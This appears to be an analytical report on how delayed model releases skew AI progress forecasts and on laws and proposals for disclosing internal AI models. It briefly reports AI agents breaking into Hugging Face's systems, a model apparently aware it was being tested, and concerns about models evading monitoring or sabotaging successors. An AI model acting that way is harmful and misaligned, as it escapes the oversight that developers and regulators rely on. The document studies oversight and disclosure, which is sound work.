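Someone who assumes that the best public model is the best model in existence will underestimate progress when releases are delayed. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, a two-month delay makes their estimate of it too low by a factor of 1.4, and a seven-month delay by a factor of 3.1. If the ECI rises 14 points a year, the same delays make their estimate about 2 and 8 points too low.

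A constant release delay doesn't change the growth rate measured from public scores. Release timing can therefore make scores beat a forecast of public scores only if delays get shorter after the forecast is made. The longer delays in 2026, for a Mythos-class model and for GPT-6 Astra, should instead have made Todd's forecast too high.

Even if Todd had been able to see every unreleased model in August 2025, most of the 62-point miss would have remained. If companies were then four and a half months ahead of their releases, the best unreleased model would have scored about 41 percent, the same as the best released model at the end of the year. That accounts for 9 points of the miss. With a seven-month lead, and assuming that scores rose evenly during 2026, the best unreleased model would have scored about 56 percent, which accounts for 24 points.

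Todd had not expected roughly the September 2026 score until 2030, more than three years later. A seven-month delay accounts for less than a fifth of that gap.

Todd blames two other mistakes. One was forecasting too slow a growth rate. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. On the ECI, halfway between 8.3 and 15.5 points a year is 11.9, or 3.6 below the faster trend. A steady 2.5-month delay hides about 3.2 points, however far ahead one forecasts. The error from the wrong growth rate passes that after about eleven months and keeps growing.

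Todd had also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. While scores are low, each doubling takes about the same amount of progress, whether from 2 to 4 percent or from 10 to 20 percent. It is therefore better to extend the trend in the odds of solving a problem (the share solved divided by the share not solved). On FrontierMath these odds grew about 34-fold during 2025, as the best score among released models rose from 2 to 40.7 percent. Growth at the same pace would have brought the score to about 89 percent by mid-September 2026, close to the actual 94. This calculation uses only released models, but it requires the score from the end of 2025, which Todd did not have in August. Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and making better forecasts afterward.

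Release timing explains the errors in revenue forecasts even less well. Customers don't pay for a model they can't use, so a longer release delay should reduce revenue and make forecasts look too high. But by July, revenue had already passed the superforecasters' figure for the end of 2026. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, projected $38 billion in annualized revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026. Anthropic had about $65 billion.

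Outdated data, a different kind of delay, did affect the revenue forecasts for 2025. The AI Digest survey gave a baseline of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the companies' total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, and the same growth from the corrected baseline gives about $22 billion. Measured in ratios, the outdated baseline therefore accounts for about half of the miss, and unexpectedly fast growth accounts for the rest.

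Release timing explains almost none of the largest error Todd found. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that included a question about when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had helped it solve one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had estimated a 7 percent chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

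### One forecasting question, step by step

Release timing matters more when a question covers only a few months. On April 20, 2026, LEAP began asking how long METR's 80 percent time horizon would be by the end of the year. This is the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, so it is shorter than the usual time horizon. The longest published at that point was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

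The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Mythos Preview. Within three weeks of the survey's start, the record had nearly reached the level experts expected in December.

METR had tested the model in March, and Anthropic had published the system card on April 7. Panelists could have known that a much stronger model existed, but not how it had scored on METR's tasks.

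The experts' forecast combined an old starting point with slow growth. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the 255 days to the end of the year means doubling about every 216 days, almost exactly METR's original seven-month trend. Recent estimates showed much faster growth. The table shows what the forecast would have been with a different starting point, a different growth rate, or both. It applies the 131-day doubling time to the 80 percent horizon because METR finds very similar trends for both reliability levels.

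| Starting point | Doubling every 216 days | Doubling every 131 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours, the best published figure | 3.4 hours | 5.8 hours |
| 3.1 hours, the early Mythos Preview | 7.0 hours | 12 hours |

The unpublished score changes the forecast by a factor of 2.1, and the growth rate changes it by a factor of 1.7, so timing mattered slightly more than the growth rate for this question. But a single model's score can easily be off by a factor of two, so some of the sudden doubling may be noise.

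The exact wording of a forecasting question determines whose choices affect how it resolves. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon*, a prediction market question, resolves as yes if METR estimates during 2026 that some model has reached three hours at 80 percent reliability. With an April 30 deadline, it would have resolved as no, although METR had tested such a model in March. METR normally waits until a model is public before publishing a score, so if METR had not made an exception for Mythos Preview, the question would have resolved as no even with a deadline in late May.

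Other questions count only released models. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR* (2025) resolves on the longest 50 percent time horizon of any model released by August 31, 2026, and allows two more months for testing. OpenAI released Astra in early September, days after the cutoff, so the extra weeks of safety work may have decided whether the model counted. Two months may also be too short for testing, since METR took 77 days to publish a score for Gemini 3 Pro.

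A third kind of question relies on reported scores. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* resolves on the "highest reported accuracy" and allows any AI system that works within realistic deployment constraints. A company could change the answer by publishing or withholding a result for a model that nobody else can use.

Some forecasters try to predict which results companies will withhold. In the AI Digest survey, many of those who explained their Cybench forecasts wrongly expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. Epoch AI believes this is one reason the median forecast was 20 points too low, along with a failure to extend existing trends.

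A result can also depend on which models have been tested. The survey forecast a score of 1.1 on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, and the official outcome was 1.13. The forecast may be less accurate than it looks, because the 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems. Nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, either of which might have scored higher.

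FrontierMath forecasts for 2025 show how an early announcement can mislead people in the other direction. In February 2025, two months after OpenAI reported that the unreleased o3 had scored about 25 percent, the median of 15 forecasters in Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024) was 65.7 percent. The released o3 then solved only about 10 percent of the problems. By late October, traders in Manifold's market of the same name gave a 57 percent chance to a final score below 35 percent, and only 9 percent to the range that proved correct. The o3 preview may explain some of the Metaculus forecasters' optimism, but 15 people are a small sample, and respondents to the much larger AI Digest survey also knew about the preview, yet their forecast was almost exactly right.

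### One release can overturn a forecast

On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted a 50 percent time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. At the time, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 22 days after the prediction and measured about 12 hours.

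In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra raised the January forecast to more than 100 hours. Restarting that forecast from the 12 hours measured in February, with the same growth rate, gives 50 to 60 hours. The new starting point therefore accounts for more than half of the revision, counted in doublings, and higher expectations of growth account for the rest. The February measurement is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra also relied on other evidence, such as agents that had written a web browser and a compiler.

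The case fits the timing explanation well, since outside testers had Opus 4.6 ten days after Cotra published the forecast. But the wait was short, and the large jump in the record from one new model made the difference.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes a similar change of mind. Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 exceeded the author's expectations. That alone would have been only a small reason to update, since some models will be larger jumps than others. Then Opus 4.6 exceeded expectations again. Random release timing should produce surprises in both directions, so repeated surprises in the same direction are better evidence than a single one that a forecaster has the growth rate wrong.

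### How the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts

*AI 2027* is documented in enough published detail to separate new evidence about AI from changes in the forecasters' calculations. In its scenario, AI takes over programming by early 2027 and builds superintelligence that year.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimates that measurable progress had gone about 65 percent as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. Counting each of the 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75 percent, but seven of them concern computing power, so the project preferred to average over categories.

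The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, against a prediction of 85 percent. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The 80 percent time horizon was on pace with a central run of the original model. It grew only 66 percent as fast as the published curve, but that gap came from an error in the curve, not from AI progress or release dates.

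*AI 2027* assumed that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of the others, but its authors now estimate a lead of zero to two months. A reader of their grading of the scenario thought that customers were getting the best coding agents only about a month after the companies had them, whereas the scenario had suggested a delay of at least four months. Twelve days after the grading was published, Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview widely, and the public waited much longer than a month for it.

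During 2025, the authors had moved their forecasts later. On December 31 they published a rebuilt forecasting model, and three months afterward they moved their dates forward again. They mainly forecast the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They gave these main reasons:

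| Change | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Use of METR's enlarged task set | Method |
| Scores for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | New results for models |
| Current doubling time cut from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) | Both: the new task set, a further look at old data, and the new scores |
| Time horizon needed for an automated coder cut from 3 years to 1 (Kokotajlo only) | Kokotajlo's impression of Claude Opus 4.6 |

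The authors did not calculate how much each change contributed. If the doubling time held steady at four months, the last change alone would bring the date forward by about six months, a third of Kokotajlo's revision.

Some of the "new results" were for models that were already out when the authors published their December model. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro in November and OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 in December, but METR didn't add their scores until February 3 and 4. Only Opus 4.6 came out after December. Part of the spring revision therefore corrected for slow testing, and the authors could have made that correction in December if the scores had been ready.

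The update appeared on April 2, five days before Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview, which its staff had been using for 37 days. The forecasters write that researchers they respect at AI companies kept telling them, publicly and privately, that AI would soon automate AI research. These claims might have made up for the missing test results, but the forecasters gave them little weight because many other researchers expected automation to take longer.

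In August, the forecasts were expanded to include two more AI Futures Project methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on revenue. According to Todd, events by October had moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes that scenario one of the more accurate forecasts of the period.

### How newspapers reported the revisions

The *Guardian* covered the December forecast under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had made substantial errors. The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* had compared the year the authors once thought most likely for the event with the authors' new median, the date by which they gave it an even chance of happening.

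A forecaster's most likely year and median year can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25 percent chance to 2027, 15 percent each to 2028 and 2029, and the rest to later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2029. A reporter who compares the two finds a two-year delay even though the forecast has not changed.

The four papers also mistook the dates on the project's website for Kokotajlo's view, but those dates came from Lifland's settings. The forecasters accept some of the blame because they had not displayed the comparable figures prominently. They did move to later dates during 2025, so the papers had the direction of the change right. But the papers' error about its size came from statistics and presentation, and an earlier model release would not have prevented it.

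Reporters also need an event to write about, and a release provides one. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) complains that every few months a new benchmark result excites journalists and the nuance gets lost. It gives no count of articles, and Good Judgment, which employs superforecasters, was defending their record against AI. The reaction to ChatGPT fits the complaint. Planned Obsolescence found ChatGPT described as "breathtaking", "dazzling" and "astounding". But language models had surprised most experts too.

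The press's focus on launches would distort its coverage even if companies released every model on the day they finished it. Reporters would still write little about the months between launches, and their verdict on a new model would still depend on which older model they compared it with. The choice of comparison was the main problem with the reception of GPT-5. A researcher could separate the effect of press habits from that of release delays by counting articles by date and checking whether their tone follows the size of each release or the pace of the underlying trend.

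### Prior beliefs and slow adoption

People who see the same releases at the same time often make very different forecasts, and release timing can't explain those differences. Late in 2025, the LEAP survey asked forecasters to predict the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent for the end of 2030, while a quarter of the superforecasters predicted at least 60 percent for 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

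The jump was smaller than it looks. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems. Even so, the result arrived within weeks, while the median expert had expected it to take five years.

In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest but were about as accurate overall. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026), Kokotajlo did worst, relative to others, on RE-Bench, where he expected more progress than occurred. If hidden models were the main cause of error, we would expect nearly everyone to have guessed too low.

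In a more direct comparison, from the 2022 tournament, a simple formula that extended current trends did better than individual forecasters across all 38 questions, which covered AI and other subjects such as climate technology. The formula used only public data, so people with the same data could have done better without inside knowledge. A formula that assumed no change also beat the forecasters, because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. Caution usually helps on such questions, and superforecasters may have kept the habit when forecasting AI, even though it doesn't usually help there.

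Another explanation is that skeptics look at different evidence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI is advancing quickly but that people and organizations will set the pace of its effects. They also see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended tasks. Someone who judges AI by its effect on offices or the economy could see little change even if every model were public.

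There is good support for the view that slow adoption can explain why people notice little change. METR finds that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic checks score it. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. But revenue and use at work have both grown faster than forecasters expected. AI assisted with 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, while most had predicted 4 percent. Slow adoption can't explain why forecasters underestimated revenue and benchmark scores.

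Nor does early access to models prevent surprises, since both ChatGPT's reception and DeepSeek V3 caught insiders off guard.

Todd found that company leaders came closest to predicting what happened. Seeing unreleased models may have helped them, but they also have commercial reasons to promise a lot. Because almost everyone else expected too little in this period, habitual optimism would have made them look well informed whether or not their private information helped. Their access also put them only months ahead, which is too short a lead to fully explain the largest errors of other groups, which ran to years.

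## What governments can see, and proposals to show them more

Legislators and regulators judge AI progress from much the same releases as journalists and forecasters do, unless a law requires companies to disclose more or a company chooses to. The first laws on the most capable models borrow from product regulation, in which most duties begin when a company puts something on the market, so they are poorly suited to models that a company uses only internally.

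### How far the law reaches internal use

The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and a code of practice details these duties for companies that sign it. Under the code, a company reports on each model, including how it has used the model to develop or evaluate other models, as Charnock and colleagues point out. But the report is due only when the company places the model on the market, according to Kwon and Casper. For internal systems, the main document is a high-level framework describing the company's approach to safety.

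Kwon and Casper think the Act could also cover internal use. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its "own use", and a model is covered once the company builds it into such a system. An internal coding agent might therefore count. The research exemption covers only systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. A company could claim the exemption for its coding agent, but the claim would be weak if the agent also answered customers' emails.

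California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, explicitly covers internal use. Every quarter, developers send the state a summary of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models. The summaries are confidential and leave out the underlying test data, and no independent party verifies them. Developers must also report serious incidents within 15 days. The law doesn't define key terms, such as what counts as using a model "extensively", and it has no register of the companies it covers.

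New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its reporting rules, published by the New York State Senate as *Reporting*, resemble California's. Large developers must send a new state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another schedule the office accepts. Incident reports must state whether internal use was involved. The developer's safety framework must also cover risks from internal use and the security of unreleased models, according to the State Senate's text. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, published by Public.Law, requires the framework to explain how the developer reviews risks before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally".

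New York goes further than California by requiring registration. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which they must renew every two years. The state will know which companies to ask about their models, but not which models they have. Registration has opened, and in November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second version that would add independent audits, give regulators more power to examine how companies develop models, and possibly limit computing resources.

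A federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have done less about internal use. Regulators could request a model's code, data and weights, but Kwon and Casper found that regulators could enforce the law only after an external release. In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress to make any federal law mainly a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If Congress overrode the state laws instead, officials could lose the quarterly summaries.

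### Three gaps in the law

Kwon and Casper group the weaknesses of these laws into three gaps. The first is scope. The laws often leave unclear whether internal use triggers a duty and where the line falls between exempt research and regulated use.

The second gap is that companies assess compliance at fixed points, but they can retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools at any time. Under the European code, the company decides which changes are important enough to require a new assessment. The two state laws don't specify which changes require new disclosures between reports.

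The third gap is that regulators can't independently find out which internal models exist. Before they can ask for information about an internal model, they need some reason to think the company has one. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site, and with drug companies, which must submit trial plans and results before they can sell a drug.

Even if companies complied perfectly with the state laws, officials would have outdated information. Suppose a company starts using a model the day after it sends its quarterly summary. The state may not hear about the model for three months. If time horizons double every 131 days, they grow by a factor of about 1.6 over that period. The next summary would describe risks but may not include a score that officials could compare with the public frontier.

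Confidentiality limits the effect further. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange their reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would inform more officials, but journalists and forecasters still couldn't read the reports. Narayan also gives officials a reason to care about unreleased models. Most of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were copies of an internal research model that the public has never been able to use.

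### Voluntary disclosure and the Mythos dispute

Companies publish more than the law requires, and Anthropic has proposed regular measurements inside AI companies. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Outsiders could use these figures as a warning that research is speeding up, but none is a capability score. Outsiders also depend on the company to choose what to publish. In a September essay quoted in Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), Amodei wrote of Anthropic's long safety documents that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

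The launch of Mythos Preview showed how a voluntary promise can leave room for dispute. Anthropic's own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required the company to publish a discussion of risk when it "publicly" deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report. The company also had to publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic published its discussion on April 7, six weeks after wide internal use began.

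A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, argues that Anthropic probably broke the rule on public deployment. Some partners had been using Mythos for several weeks by April 7. Anthropic's system card seemed to treat the April release as a public deployment, although only selected organizations had access. If that release counted, the post argues, the partners' earlier access should have counted too. A commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means access for the general public, and that the system card's wording may have been left over from a plan for a wider release. Another commenter objected that Anthropic shouldn't benefit from the ambiguity of its own promises.

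The post's conclusion about the 30-day rule is less certain. If Anthropic had determined on February 24 that the model posed significant extra risk, the deadline would have been about March 25. But the policy set no date for making that determination. Anthropic rated one category of risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and readers disagree about whether such an increase is significant.

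Under the 30-day rule, the public could have seen the discussion at most about 13 days earlier. It might have appeared earlier still if the partners' first access had counted as public deployment, but the exact date of that access is unknown. In either case, the policy required a discussion of how the new model changed the risks, and that discussion did not have to include benchmark scores.

### A list of facts, and assessments of whole companies

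Charnock and colleagues propose a standard list of facts for companies to disclose about the models they use internally. It covers what the models can do, what staff use them for, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. For example, a company would disclose how long its agents run without human direction and what share of changes to its training systems an expert reviews. It would also report scores on a few public benchmarks relevant to AI research, at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

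The benchmark rule would give outsiders dated scores for unreleased models if companies published them. For Mythos Preview, a 90-day deadline counted from February 24 would have fallen on May 25, seven weeks after Anthropic published its results. Earlier disclosure would therefore depend mostly on the requirement to report at major updates, and someone would have to define a major update. Charnock and colleagues suggest using RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, but acknowledge that the best models may soon score too high on both for further gains to show.

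METR proposes examining a company's internal use of AI as a whole. It would assess whether internal incidents point to worse hidden problems, whether agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI speeds up the company's research. It has run two such exercises, one in February and March 2026 and the other from August to October.

If METR repeated these assessments on fixed dates, a company could no longer postpone scrutiny by postponing a launch. Outsiders would also get evidence during periods without releases, when they might otherwise conclude that progress had stopped. But the findings would have to come out quickly. METR published the report on its first exercise on May 19, 64 days after the study period ended, and by then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's redactions also limited what readers could learn from the second exercise.

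Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues for looking beyond launches. Until recently, outside testers often saw only a model's final version, shortly before release, so they couldn't have caught incidents earlier in development. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators inside a company check its specific safety claims and publish what they find. It warns that this will achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the company ignores their findings.

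Anthropic has since given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The access could produce a dated record of capability if evaluators ran the same tests at regular intervals and had the right to publish the scores, though access alone doesn't guarantee either.

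### A waiting period for new models

Amodei has proposed legislation with "speed limits" on AI development. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop more capable ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated the effect with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In its forecasts, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version delayed it by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker.

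The wait would also reduce the public's disadvantage, but only by delaying the company's use of the model for capabilities research. A 60-day wait, counted from February 24 for simplicity, would have kept Anthropic from using Mythos Preview for that research until April 25. If all other dates had stayed the same, outsiders would have had the system card 18 days before the research could begin, and general release of a model of the same class would have come 45 days after that point instead of 105. The public would have received nothing sooner, and staff could still have used the model for other work during the wait.

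Enforcing a wait would require records that outsiders currently lack, such as the dates when training ended and research use began. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing work, including the model and chip-hours used. Auditors could then check whether a company had used a new model for research too early. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic system couldn't withstand determined cheating, but they think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent.

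If regulators published the dates, analysts could measure internal delays properly for the first time. They still wouldn't know how capable the models were, because a waiting period doesn't require test results.

### Release first, then research

Patel would add to the waiting period a condition that the public must be able to use a model for at least 90 days before the company uses it to build a successor. Companies could still take time to develop safeguards and would not have to release every model. They could also sell a restricted version of a model, such as Fable 5, while using a less restricted version internally.

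Patel argues that a model too dangerous to release to the public is also too dangerous to use for building the next generation of AI. If a company can't stop its model from helping a customer make a weapon, it can't be sure of stopping the model from sabotaging its successor. The argument is persuasive for the risk that a model evades control, but weaker for the risk of misuse. Anthropic can vet its employees, while a public release also reaches criminals who will keep trying to get around the filters.

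This proposal would change how outsiders see progress more than any other. Under Patel's rule, Anthropic could not have used the Mythos class for capabilities research until September 7, 90 days after Fable 5's release, unless it had released the model earlier. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the 90 days keep running while access is suspended, as it was three days after that release. Anyone could test the models that companies used for research, and the newest public models would often be stronger. The rule would also cover models that a company uses but does not plan to release, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

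The public might still not see the most important abilities. Patel suggests public versions could refuse to do advanced AI research, so foreign rivals can't use them to catch up. But lawmakers worried about self-improving AI most need to know how well a model does that research. Ordinary users and independent benchmark teams couldn't measure this ability on the restricted version, so official testers would need access to the full one.

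### What should a speed limit measure?

Any rule about "much stronger" models needs a way to measure strength. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text before its later training. Companies would agree not to go below a given loss until they could better understand and monitor their models.

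Kaplan (2026) replies in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is useful for research but has three drawbacks as a limit. The clearest is that it captures nothing a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's paper, says that GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. It also says that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the stronger o3.

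Companies could also easily make a model's loss look worse, for example by changing the last stage of pretraining, because customers don't pay for low loss. A company could lower an overall capability score only by making the product worse or lying about the results. Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which might be less safe. Among four recent Claude models, the larger ones behaved better in Anthropic's automated safety tests. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary because the largest model also seemed most aware that it was being tested.

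Kaplan proposes tracking several measures together: loss, a capability index such as the ECI, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The index would be the most useful of these to outsiders. The paper gives scores for three unreleased models, which is an example of what such disclosure could look like. The table compares them with the best Claude model Anthropic had released by the same month.

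| Month in 2026 | Unreleased model | Best released Claude model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 175.8 | Fable 5.1, 174.6 | 1.2 points |
| September | 181.8 | Opus 5.5, 177.4 | 4.4 points |
| November | 186.3 | Fable 5.2, 179.4 | 6.9 points |

These are the best public figures on how far one company's internal models are ahead of its products. From Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November, Anthropic's released models gained 9.5 points in five months. At that pace, the November difference is worth about three and a half months of progress. The difference also grew steadily over the autumn, which supports the claim that the gap between internal and public models is widening. The September model already scored higher than Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, according to Bogaart and colleagues. (At one point 机器之心 puts that release in September, which appears to be a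 slip.)

The figures give only a month for each model, so a date could be several weeks off. They also come from Anthropic's own index, which nobody outside the company can fully reproduce and which uses a different scale from the one Anthropic used in June. OpenAI's chart included an unreleased model too, but gave only its loss, which doesn't show how far the model is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra after full training.

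### Why training computation is a poor guide

Without scores, outsiders often estimate a model's strength from the amount of computation used to train it. Anthropic disclosed in December that public estimates of this amount had been too high. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Kaplan attributes recent gains mainly to better algorithms and thinks a company could stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single training run.

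SB 53 and the RAISE Act both use 10^26 operations as their threshold for a frontier model, so they may not cover some strong models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic wants to lower the threshold to 10^25, although it expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

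Readers can easily infer too much from the disclosure. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that "most" Claude models could exclude the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable. But even if those models are above the threshold, a regulator who tracks only large training runs could miss other important models.

### Which proposals would produce scores?

Under existing laws and most of the proposals, officials would learn more about risk than about capability. The table shows what each law or proposal could add to an outsider's view of progress.

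| Law or proposal | Dated capability scores? | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Not required | Confidential summaries of risk from internal use |
| Charnock and colleagues' list | Yes, at major updates or every 90 days | Uses, safeguards and oversight |
| METR's company assessments | Only if METR tests the models and may publish scores | Risks and the pace of research |
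| Amodei's waiting period | No | Dates of training and research use, if regulators publish them |
| Patel's amendment | Yes, from anyone who tests the public version | Experience from ordinary use |
| Kaplan's set of measures | Yes, if companies publish the index scores | Loss, evasion of monitoring and the effect of AI on research |

Publishing a model's score with the date staff first used it would most directly correct a mistaken impression that progress has stalled or leapt. Analysts could then plot the model's first internal use separately from its release. Descriptions of risk can't be plotted this way, though they may be more useful to an official deciding whether a model is safe.

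### The costs of disclosure

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this information private. Charnock and colleagues warn that details of how a company divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy, or that it has started training a new model. Descriptions of safeguards could help attackers or a misaligned model get around them. Learning of a large shift of computing power toward internal use could also alarm competitors and make them speed up their own research. McCandlish acknowledged that even Anthropic's limited disclosure about training computation put it at a competitive disadvantage.

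Companies can reduce these drawbacks by giving detailed evidence to regulators or auditors and publishing only a summary. Capability scores are easier to share than most other information, since a score and its date reveal little about how a company built its model. Still, a very high score could spur competitors as much as a leaked research plan would.

Patel's amendment carries a different risk, because it gives more people the chance to misuse a strong model. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would have to choose between a risky release and slower research. Anthropic faced a milder version of this choice in the autumn. It held back general releases because its misuse filters weren't good enough, and it limited staff use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

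When rules begin only at release, each new requirement, such as a detailed report or an audit, makes it more attractive for a company to use a model internally instead of selling it. This incentive would be strongest for a model that speeds up AI research, because it can be valuable to its owner without any customers. Applying the same requirements from the first extensive internal use would remove the incentive, provided that the law defined "extensive" and regulators could find out when such use began.
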